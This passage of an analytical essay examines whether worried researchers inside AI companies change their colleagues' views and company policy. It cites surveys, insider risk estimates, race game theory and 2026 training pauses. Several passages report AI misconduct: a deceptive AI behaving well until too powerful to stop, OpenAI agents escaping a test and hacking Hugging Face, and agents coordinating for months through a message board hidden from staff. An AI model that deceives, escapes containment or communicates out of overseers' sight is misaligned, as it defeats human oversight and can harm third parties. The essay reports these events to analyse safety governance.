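Preparation has been much patchier. American states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, but many deal with issues like deepfakes and mental health chatbots. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more relevant to the control problem. It requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In early 2025 the Trump administration revoked an order that had required reports on advanced models. In Congress, industry's share of the witnesses has risen from 13 to 37 percent since 2017,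 while academia's has fallen to 15 percent. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, found that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. A third of that debate now concerns work. AI gets much more attention than it did in 2014, but this is hardly the serious preparation described in step 2.

Experts worried about AGI can also raise the alarm without building anything, for example by writing opinion pieces. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary finding was that academics led the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. They also suggest that the debate has become more concerned with risk. The politicians' relative silence suggests that the academics had not yet persuaded what Bostrom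 called "broad sectors of society", so the study doesn't refute step 4.

Delaying superintelligence is also a more direct way to gain time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. A delay adds years at the end, when society is already paying attention, so it lengthens the warning on either timeline. However, it is difficult to get companies and governments to agree to one.

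### Accidents as warnings

If people react to what they can see, an accident may alarm them more than any product launch. This is awkward for safety-minded researchers inside AI companies, because preventing accidents is a large part of what they hope to do there.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a probable death. Their argument against AI safety measures has four premises:

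- A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. A researcher who patches small faults would be helping a company go on to build something stronger.

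The paper considers three responses to its argument. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, other measures might limit the damage when failure comes, or people might learn enough from a serious first failure to do better afterwards. The philosophers reply that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, which destruction doesn't require. Even if safety keeps pace with danger, they argue, a temporary lapse will eventually coincide with a very powerful system. These replies make it hard to believe in perfect safety over centuries. They are less convincing about the next decade or two, when control research might succeed or governments might halt AI development. One reader objected, in the LessWrong discussion *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, that the example of giving a climber chalk fits badly because the main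 safety measure people now argue for is a pause or a halt, which would stop the climb instead of helping it continue.

That paper is mostly about the size of the first disaster. The idea that society may need small accidents as warnings comes from a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein. They argue that one way for humanity to survive is to ban research into more powerful AI, and that people who favour a ban should use accidents to win support for it. Preventing small accidents then has a hidden drawback, because it may leave the public complacent.

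In a reply published in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could explain away a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one might come too late to act on. A deceptive AI might give no warning at all, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they used it to argue for a ban.

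Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to bring about a ban, and they suggest this might mean supporting faster automation for a time. Like Drexler's proposal, theirs speeds up a harm so that people will react to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in December 2025 that they knew of no good examples of labour unrest permanently stopping automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also pointed out that AI becomes harder to get rid of as businesses use it more widely.

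The three philosophers replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident to win policy changes once it has happened, so insiders can still work to prevent accidents. The philosophers' original proposal also covers near accidents. An insider who gets a company to publish its near misses warns society without casualties, though the warning will probably shock fewer people than an accident would.

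Even a real shock may achieve little. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an event must meet to bring about an effective response. Among other things, it must come early enough, be vivid and sudden, and surprise people, who must then blame AI and turn against further development, with a workable policy ready to adopt. Covid caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. When Anthropic addressed the use of its model in cyberattacks, it argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. The essay concludes that quite plausibly no warning will bring an adequate response. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* is slightly more hopeful, but notes that NASA could learn from the Apollo 1 fire because its engineers understood their rocket well enough to work out what went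 wrong.

The need for suddenness is a particular problem for Drexler's argument. A project that starts early and progresses slowly gives people time to get used to each new machine, so some of the extra years it provides may pass with hardly anyone feeling warned.

### Alarming people on purpose

A researcher who follows Drexler's argument supports a project partly so that it will alarm people. Bostrom discussed the argument in a passage about politics, where others may ignore, misunderstand or distort any message, and its effects may be nothing like what the sender intended. This makes it tempting to say whatever will produce the right reaction instead of what one believes. Häggström was highly suspicious of this. He wrote that if everyone said only what was strategically best, nobody could tell any longer what anyone actually thought was right, which he called a "nightmare scenario". Bostrom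 had similar qualms. He wrote that the practice, taken to its limit, "would kill candor", and he thought that people who try to outwit one another waste time and energy and make it harder for anyone to speak and be believed.

This objection also has a practical side. A large project alarms people because they take it as a sign that competent experts expect it to succeed. If they learn that some of those experts joined to frighten them, the project becomes weaker evidence that X is coming. The same experts will have told funders and students that the work was worth doing, so anyone who discovers the plan has reason to doubt both their enthusiasm and their warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise a similar problem in their own proposal, which would need one group to speed up automation while another built a coalition against AI. They leave open whether anyone could organise this without the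 plan becoming known and defeating itself.

Häggström's main defence doesn't depend on secrecy in this way. A researcher who joins the field to make it take the control problem seriously can say so to colleagues from the start, and Häggström said so on his blog.

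## How a concerned researcher can change colleagues' views

Being open about a worry, as Häggström was, does not by itself make colleagues share it. A researcher can influence them in several ways, some of which involve no persuasion.

### Ways to have an influence

The least demanding way for researchers to change colleagues' views is to state their own concern openly. Researchers judge what is respectable partly by what they think their peers believe, and they can be wrong about their peers. In 2016, when the research group AI Impacts first surveyed machine-learning researchers, 47 percent said that society should give AI safety research more priority or much more. Slate Star Codex wrote that anyone who claimed that real AI researchers did not believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong". An openly worried colleague helps to correct the same mistake. John Schulman, now chief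 scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from staff of frontier AI companies. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people know what others think and know that the others know it too.

This does little to support Häggström's choice of AGI research over control research. AI Impacts invites everyone who has published at certain conferences, whatever their topic, so a control researcher with a paper there counts as much as anyone else. A researcher also has to be publicly counted as worried, and a stranger would not have known from Häggström's papers that he was.

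An insider has a clearer advantage in argument. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of safety advocates as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". They are readier to trust a colleague whose methods they use every day. Even so, academics have a professional reason to resist forecasts of catastrophe. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, traces their caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a reputation for overpromising. Academics who remember those years may hear a prediction that AI will kill everyone as more of the same hype.

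Demonstrations may work better than predictions. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Six stressed spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Two thought the way to argue for higher standards was to show what models can do and how fast they improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the 17, hoped that developers would test each model and notice a trend towards danger several versions before the dangerous one, early enough to prepare. All 17 already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, so these are their opinions about what persuades people who don't. If these opinions are right, the most persuasive insider may be someone who tests models for dangerous abilities rather than someone who makes models stronger.

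Hiring can change a team without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two of a team's ten members are worried about the control problem, and two of the others leave. If the team replaces them with worried recruits, the worried share doubles to 40 percent. But if those recruits would otherwise have worked on the control problem, the wider field is worse off.

Teaching is slower, and students can influence professors too. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Many of these newcomers want to do mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and their demand for supervisors has drawn some academics into the subject. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, gave some mundane reasons for this: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there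 is free pizza". A professor may change topic for these reasons without ever having heard a good argument about the control problem from a colleague.

A few conference organisers can set norms for a whole field's papers. In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to discuss the broader impact of their work, and a year later it moved the subject into a checklist. Conferences pick their organisers from among respected researchers, so technical standing also helps a researcher gain this kind of influence. It helps less inside a company, where management controls publication. One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that combed through papers for unflattering implications. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides.

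Someone who runs a research group can decide whom to hire and what counts as good work without first persuading colleagues. But few people reach that position, and doing so takes years. If a company has 5,000 researchers and 50 such posts, an average entrant has about a 1 percent chance of holding one at any given time.

### How a small group tips a larger one

In a May 2015 interview with The Register, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, Bostrom said he hoped for researchers who combined great ability with altruism. The more of them who entered early, he said, "the more I think the culture of the field will be shaped". That is plausible, since a field's first members train and select the next ones. But Bostrom was talking about people who would work on the control problem in close contact with AI practitioners, so his remark supports entering control research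 early and applies to AGI research only by analogy.

A well-known experiment suggests how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's convention. The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues published it in 2018 as *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a program paired the players and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned a little money if they chose the same name and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, yet every group soon settled on one name.

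The experimenters then added confederates who kept insisting on one new name. When confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, the group kept the old name. When they reached a quarter, most of the others switched, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference. The threshold was also near 25 percent in the team's mathematical model, though it rises if players remember more past rounds.

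If concern about AI spread this way, a lone newcomer to a field with few worried researchers would change nothing. Even in 2023, the share of worried researchers in the field was probably well below a quarter. In that year's AI Impacts survey, 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been "a particular interest" of theirs, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats this as a rough upper limit on the share in the AI safety community. But the relevant group may be a single team rather than the whole field. Two people make up a quarter of a team of eight, so ten worried researchers could tip five such teams by joining in pairs, but none if each joined a different team.

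Colleagues' beliefs about risk are probably harder to change than the players' choice of name. Any name for a stranger's face is as good as another, and the players were paid only for agreeing, so once enough partners had switched, a player lost nothing by switching too. A researcher who comes to believe that AGI could kill everyone gets no such reward, and has a new reason to doubt their own work. Unlike the choice of name, the belief is true or false regardless of how many colleagues hold it. The experiment also recorded only what players typed, so it could not detect players who used the new name but privately preferred the old one.

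Some norms in a research field resemble the naming game because people want to match their colleagues. One example is whether a speaker can mention extinction without embarrassment. A committed minority might therefore make the control problem respectable long before it changes anyone's estimate of the danger.

### What researchers tell surveys

The AI Impacts surveys show roughly that pattern. In each one, researchers divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Another question was how much more or less society should prioritise AI safety research than it does now. Slate Star Codex reported the 2016 figures, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the later rounds.

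| Year | Replies | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 | 5% | 70% |

The median researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same for seven years, while support for safety research rose by 23 points. Almost all of that rise came before ChatGPT. The 2022 survey closed a few months before the launch, and the next one took place almost a year after it. ChatGPT changed newspaper coverage and the agenda in Congress but seems to have had little effect on researchers' answers, perhaps because they already knew what language models could do. The last two rows are not perfectly comparable, because in 2023 AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six.

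The surveys also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median was 5 percent on two versions of this question and 10 percent on a third. The median was also 5 percent among people who said they had given the social impacts of such machines little or very little thought, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. If long discussions with worried colleagues had raised the field's median, this group should have had a lower one. But groups with different views can have the same median, because people favor round numbers. A colleague may also persuade someone that the problem deserves work without changing their estimate of its probability.

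Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how these questions were framed, and cites critics who complain that speculating about the future distracts from harms like discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before they were asked about extinction.

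*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. In the same survey, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 percent saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, since someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can easily worry more about something already happening. But they suggest that the concern is shallow for most researchers, which is a problem for an argument that depends on them acting on it.

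The survey also has weaknesses. It took place in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of those invited replied, compared with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey.

More recent surveys look gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The 272 participants, who were experts on AI risk, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A cross-section of conference authors would be expected to give lower figures. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier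 AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts had found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion has probably shifted, but these surveys cannot show by how much because they asked different people different questions.

### What Hubinger and Marks said

The strongest statements of concern now come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and two senior safety researchers there publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The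 Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future ones that improve themselves.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

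Others gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates or coordinates a slowdown. Christiano had guessed that his own work brought powerful AI a few days closer. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

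Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Those motives might explain an official statement better than they explain an employee's admission that the company has no plan. Axios also reports that dozens of people inside the companies sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months.

A more serious difficulty is that Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Irving all made their names in safety research. People who choose that work are usually worried before they start, so their estimates are weak evidence of whether they have persuaded the engineers who train the models. Hubinger's figure is also not far from mainstream opinion. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the typical respondent in the 2022 survey already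 put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. However, that question set no deadline, while Hubinger's figure covers only a decade.

Marks's remark about seniority bears more directly on the influence argument, but the pattern it describes has several possible explanations. Senior staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models before others do. A company that presents itself as careful may be more likely to promote worried people. Or earlier hires may have been more worried when they joined. Suppose 80 of a company's first 100 employees joined because they were worried, and only 360 of the next 900 did. The earlier employees would be twice as likely to be concerned even if nobody at the company had changed anyone's mind.

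If the people who make the decisions are already the most worried, for whatever reason, a junior newcomer can hope to achieve less. The newcomer has little to tell them, and the colleagues left to persuade are mostly junior.

### Talking mostly to one another

Safety researchers often direct their arguments at people who already agree. Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which newcomers can join only after existing members trust their work. Many of the people involved also live together or date one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Several experts in *Big Picture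 AI Safety* counted insularity among the movement's mistakes.

Public events may not reach many sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event and found that people put the risk at about 50 percent before anyone had spoken, ten times the median estimate among AI researchers.

Insularity saves time, which matters to people who expect AGI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. But insularity does nothing to persuade colleagues who disagree, and it may leave mistakes uncorrected. Some researchers have warned that papers on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, come mostly from a small, overlapping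 set of authors who are prone to groupthink. The influence argument depends on the newcomer's worry being well founded, so if a closed circle has exaggerated part of that worry, there is no benefit in spreading that part.

Häggström chose better on this point than the successors who join companies where many colleagues are already worried. Someone who takes the influence argument seriously should look for a university department or a company with no safety team.

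### Who or what changed their minds

Concern can spread through a field without any insider causing it, and some of it came from outside writing. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's work, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join the field. Yudkowsky reached them by writing online, without working at a company that was building AGI.

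AI's progress persuaded others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, after seeing what the latest language models could do. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July 2026 letter, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still "surprised again and again" by the speed of its progress. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* similarly observes that academics need to speculate little now that so many capabilities already exist.

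Concerned people also choose where to work. Coxon, who had been at both companies, thought that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the risks well. If he was right, the power of the models cannot fully explain the difference, because both companies had similarly powerful ones. But a group that left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic, which has attracted like-minded applicants ever since. Self-selection therefore explains the difference at least as well as persuasion between colleagues does.

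Colleagues' influence may explain some of the 23-point rise in support for safety research, since its timing counts against ChatGPT as the cause. But between 2016 and 2022 researchers also saw GPT-3 and could read several popular books on the subject, so the rise isn't clear evidence that colleagues changed anyone's views. Even if colleagues caused the whole rise, everyone who spoke up would share the credit, including those who worked only on control.

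Better data could separate these explanations. A company could ask all its staff the same questions when they join and every six months afterwards, and record who works with whom. If self-selection explains the concern, recruits will arrive worried and change little. If more capable models explain it, people across the company will become more worried soon after a stronger model appears, regardless of whom they work with. Outside writing should make those who read it more worried, whether or not their team has a worried member. Only influence from colleagues would make a team more worried after a worried person joins while similar teams, with the same models and reading, stay as they were.

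The comparison would still mislead if worried people chose teams that were already moving toward their view. Assigning some recruits to teams by lottery would address this. The survey would also have to follow people who leave, because average concern at a company rises when its least worried staff resign, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Individual influence is plausible, but nobody has collected the data needed to measure it. In 2014, a small chance of persuading a colleague could have made joining AGI research better than doing nothing, and the evidence doesn't rule out that chance. But the surveys and insiders' statements give no reason to expect that an ordinary researcher would persuade enough colleagues for this to do more good than a career spent directly on the control problem.

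## Whether concerned staff change what AI companies do

Concern about AGI does not reliably keep people from building it. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AGI before they started and had far more say over their companies than any employee does, yet all three companies joined the race to build it. Two of them began partly because their founders distrusted a company already in the race.

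Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The next year he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis has since described a plan to slow down as AGI approached and bring in outstanding mathematicians and scientists to examine the system. The plan can work only if the company is well ahead and free to stop. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 after agreeing to set up an ethics board, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused to give the founders the greater independence they had long sought.

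Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he proposed a new laboratory in an email to Elon Musk, which became public years later in the lawsuit between them. He argued that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit, to keep it free of investors' demands. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

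Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. In a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that much safety research needs the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence policy and industry norms. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude four months later. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) say that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They add that such companies may become more driven by profit as the amount of money at stake grows.

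The founders can reply that somebody would have built AGI anyway, and that without them a less careful company would now be in front. This is partly plausible, since Google had its own deep learning group by 2011 and plenty of money, so a world without DeepMind and OpenAI would still have had a strong contender. Anthropic can also point to its influence on other companies' safety policies. In September 2023 it published a policy that made developing stronger models depend on safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months.

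Each time, the company the founders feared had itself been shaped by people worried about AI. OpenAI's founders feared Google, whose AI work was partly in the hands of DeepMind's worried founders. Anthropic's founders feared OpenAI, which they had helped to build. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 because it would be more careful than its rivals was making the same bet as OpenAI's first employees six years earlier, and Anthropic's founders had lost enough confidence in that earlier bet to leave. The third company may still turn out to be more careful, but its founders' sincerity is weak evidence that it will. A new company also needs customers and investors to stay near the front, and winning customers gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

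This history is biased because it leaves out worried people who decided not to build anything and so left no company behind. It shows that people can sincerely fear AGI and still race towards it, but not how often concern leads people to hold back.

### Why two worried companies may still race

Greed would explain the founders' conduct, but so would a problem that even companies with no interest in money would face. Suppose that only two companies can build AGI and that each cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. The table gives the risk of catastrophe as either company sees it.

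| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own company slows | 5% | 25% |
| Own company races | 12% | 20% |

If the rival slows, a company does better to slow too, because it expects a 5 percent risk instead of 12. If the rival races, the company does better to race, because it trusts itself more than its rival and expects a 20 percent risk if both race but 25 percent if the rival finishes alone. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither company can lower the risk by changing course on its own. Concern makes mutual slowing stable but doesn't get the companies out of mutual racing.

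A company can slow without being certain that its rival will too. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, the expected risk is 5 + 20*p* percent if the company slows and 12 + 8*p* percent if it races. Slowing is better whenever *p* is below 7/12, or about 58 percent, so the company needs to be only about 42 percent confident that the rival will slow. More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are four, and a single one racing is enough to cause the full added risk. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is 41 percent, just short of what the company needs.

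If staff convinced these companies that every figure in the table should be twice as high, the threshold would still be 58 percent, so more alarm would not help. Evidence about the rival would help, and so would a more modest view of themselves. When only one company races, it puts the risk at 12 percent, while the other puts it at 25. If both accepted the midpoint of 18.5 percent, slowing would be better for each whatever its rival did, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. A researcher who persuades colleagues that their company is no more trustworthy than its rival may therefore do more good than one who persuades them that AGI is dangerous.

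Safety research can instead make a company more willing to race. If a safety team convinces its company that racing alone carries only a 4 percent risk, the company will race even when its rival has slowed, unless the same research also makes mutual slowing safer. Coxon charges that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are locked in a race. That description fits a company that is too confident in itself at least as well as one that has too little fear.

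Profit gives companies another reason not to slow down. If a company values the money from racing as much as it would value a cut of *b* percentage points in the risk, it slows down only when *p* is below (7 − *b*)/12.

| Value of racing, in points of risk | Confidence in the rival needed before slowing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 7 or more | No confidence is enough |

When *b* is between 7 and 15, both companies would prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing, yet each would race even if it were sure the other would slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) makes the same comparison. Companies in that position need an agreement that someone can enforce, whereas when *b* is below 7 it is enough for each to believe that the other will keep the agreement.

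Concerned staff can make a difference here by getting management to give catastrophe more weight relative to profit. If they lower *b* from 10 to 4, a company that would have broken any unenforced agreement would instead keep one it trusted. Nobody outside would notice the change until there was an agreement to keep, so this kind of influence is easy to underrate and just as easy to claim without evidence.

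### Promises that gave way

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a better test of staff influence than most researchers will get. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with the goal of working out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised share and that management repeatedly turned down its requests.

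The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the total then grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent. If a co-founder could not get the computing power even with a public promise, an ordinary researcher without one should expect less. The team's concern did change where people worked. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar research, and Sutskever started another company, Safe Superintelligence.

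In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. Altman returned within five days. The staff overturned the board's decision, but they did it to restore an executive whom the directors no longer trusted, at a time when many employees were waiting to sell shares. Employees can change a company quickly when most of them want the same thing, but whether the change makes it safer depends on what they want.

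Anthropic's reversal is harder to blame on indifference. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge from its 2023 policy to halt the training of stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

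In the two-company example, the old pledge commits a company to slow down even when its rival races, which is the outcome the slowing company rates worst. A company that cared only about survival would want to get out of the pledge, but so would a company preparing to sell shares, so the decision to drop it doesn't show which motive was at work. The decision does undermine the idea that concerned people can bind their employer in advance, because people worried about catastrophe were largely responsible for both the policy and its removal.

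In April 2025, OpenAI also added to its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned models (those adapted with further training), but he was glad to see the rules updated.

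Staff might have more control over what safety research a company does than over how fast it develops AI. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Nineteen were about the inner workings of models, where the commercial benefit is less obvious, so researchers' interests probably influenced the choice of topic. None dealt with dangers from several AI systems interacting, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, two years later, OpenAI learned its agents had collaborated for months through a message board its staff did not know about. The companies may have done relevant work without publishing it, but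 any such work did not help OpenAI notice the message board.

### The letter and the pauses

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The developer Simon Willison dates it to 28 July and reports 1,324 signatories a few days later. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In the two-company example, this amounts to asking for help in trusting their rivals. They neither asked their employers to stop nor threatened to stop working themselves.

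The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. This support from management makes the letter poor evidence that staff pushed reluctant managers into anything, and an employee risks little by signing what the chief executive has signed. Years of argument inside the companies may still have won those managers over long before.

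Training pauses followed within weeks, and the order of events helps to sort out the causes.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a global mechanism for pausing AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish the letter |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its unreleased Astra model may have critical hacking abilities |
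| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |

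Some people in the industry credited the letter. Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the August announcements were a "Pacing the frontier success story". In a later article, Nolan wrote that the companies had acted partly in response to the letter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead cites the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and doesn't mention the letter. A company would naturally prefer to present a pause as its own decision. But OpenAI also writes that it stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident, which it had disclosed a week before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that first stop.

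The break-in was probably the main cause of the August pause as well. OpenAI had employed concerned staff since 2015, but Forlini reports that this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, so something new must have prompted the decision. Altman told reporters the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Worried staff still deserve some credit for rules they had written earlier. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra might be at that level, it already had a rule to apply. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical.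 Drafting such a rule in a quiet year may have more effect than arguing for a pause during a crisis. Enforcement still depended on OpenAI's leaders, who could approve or reject the recommendations of the group that oversaw the rule.

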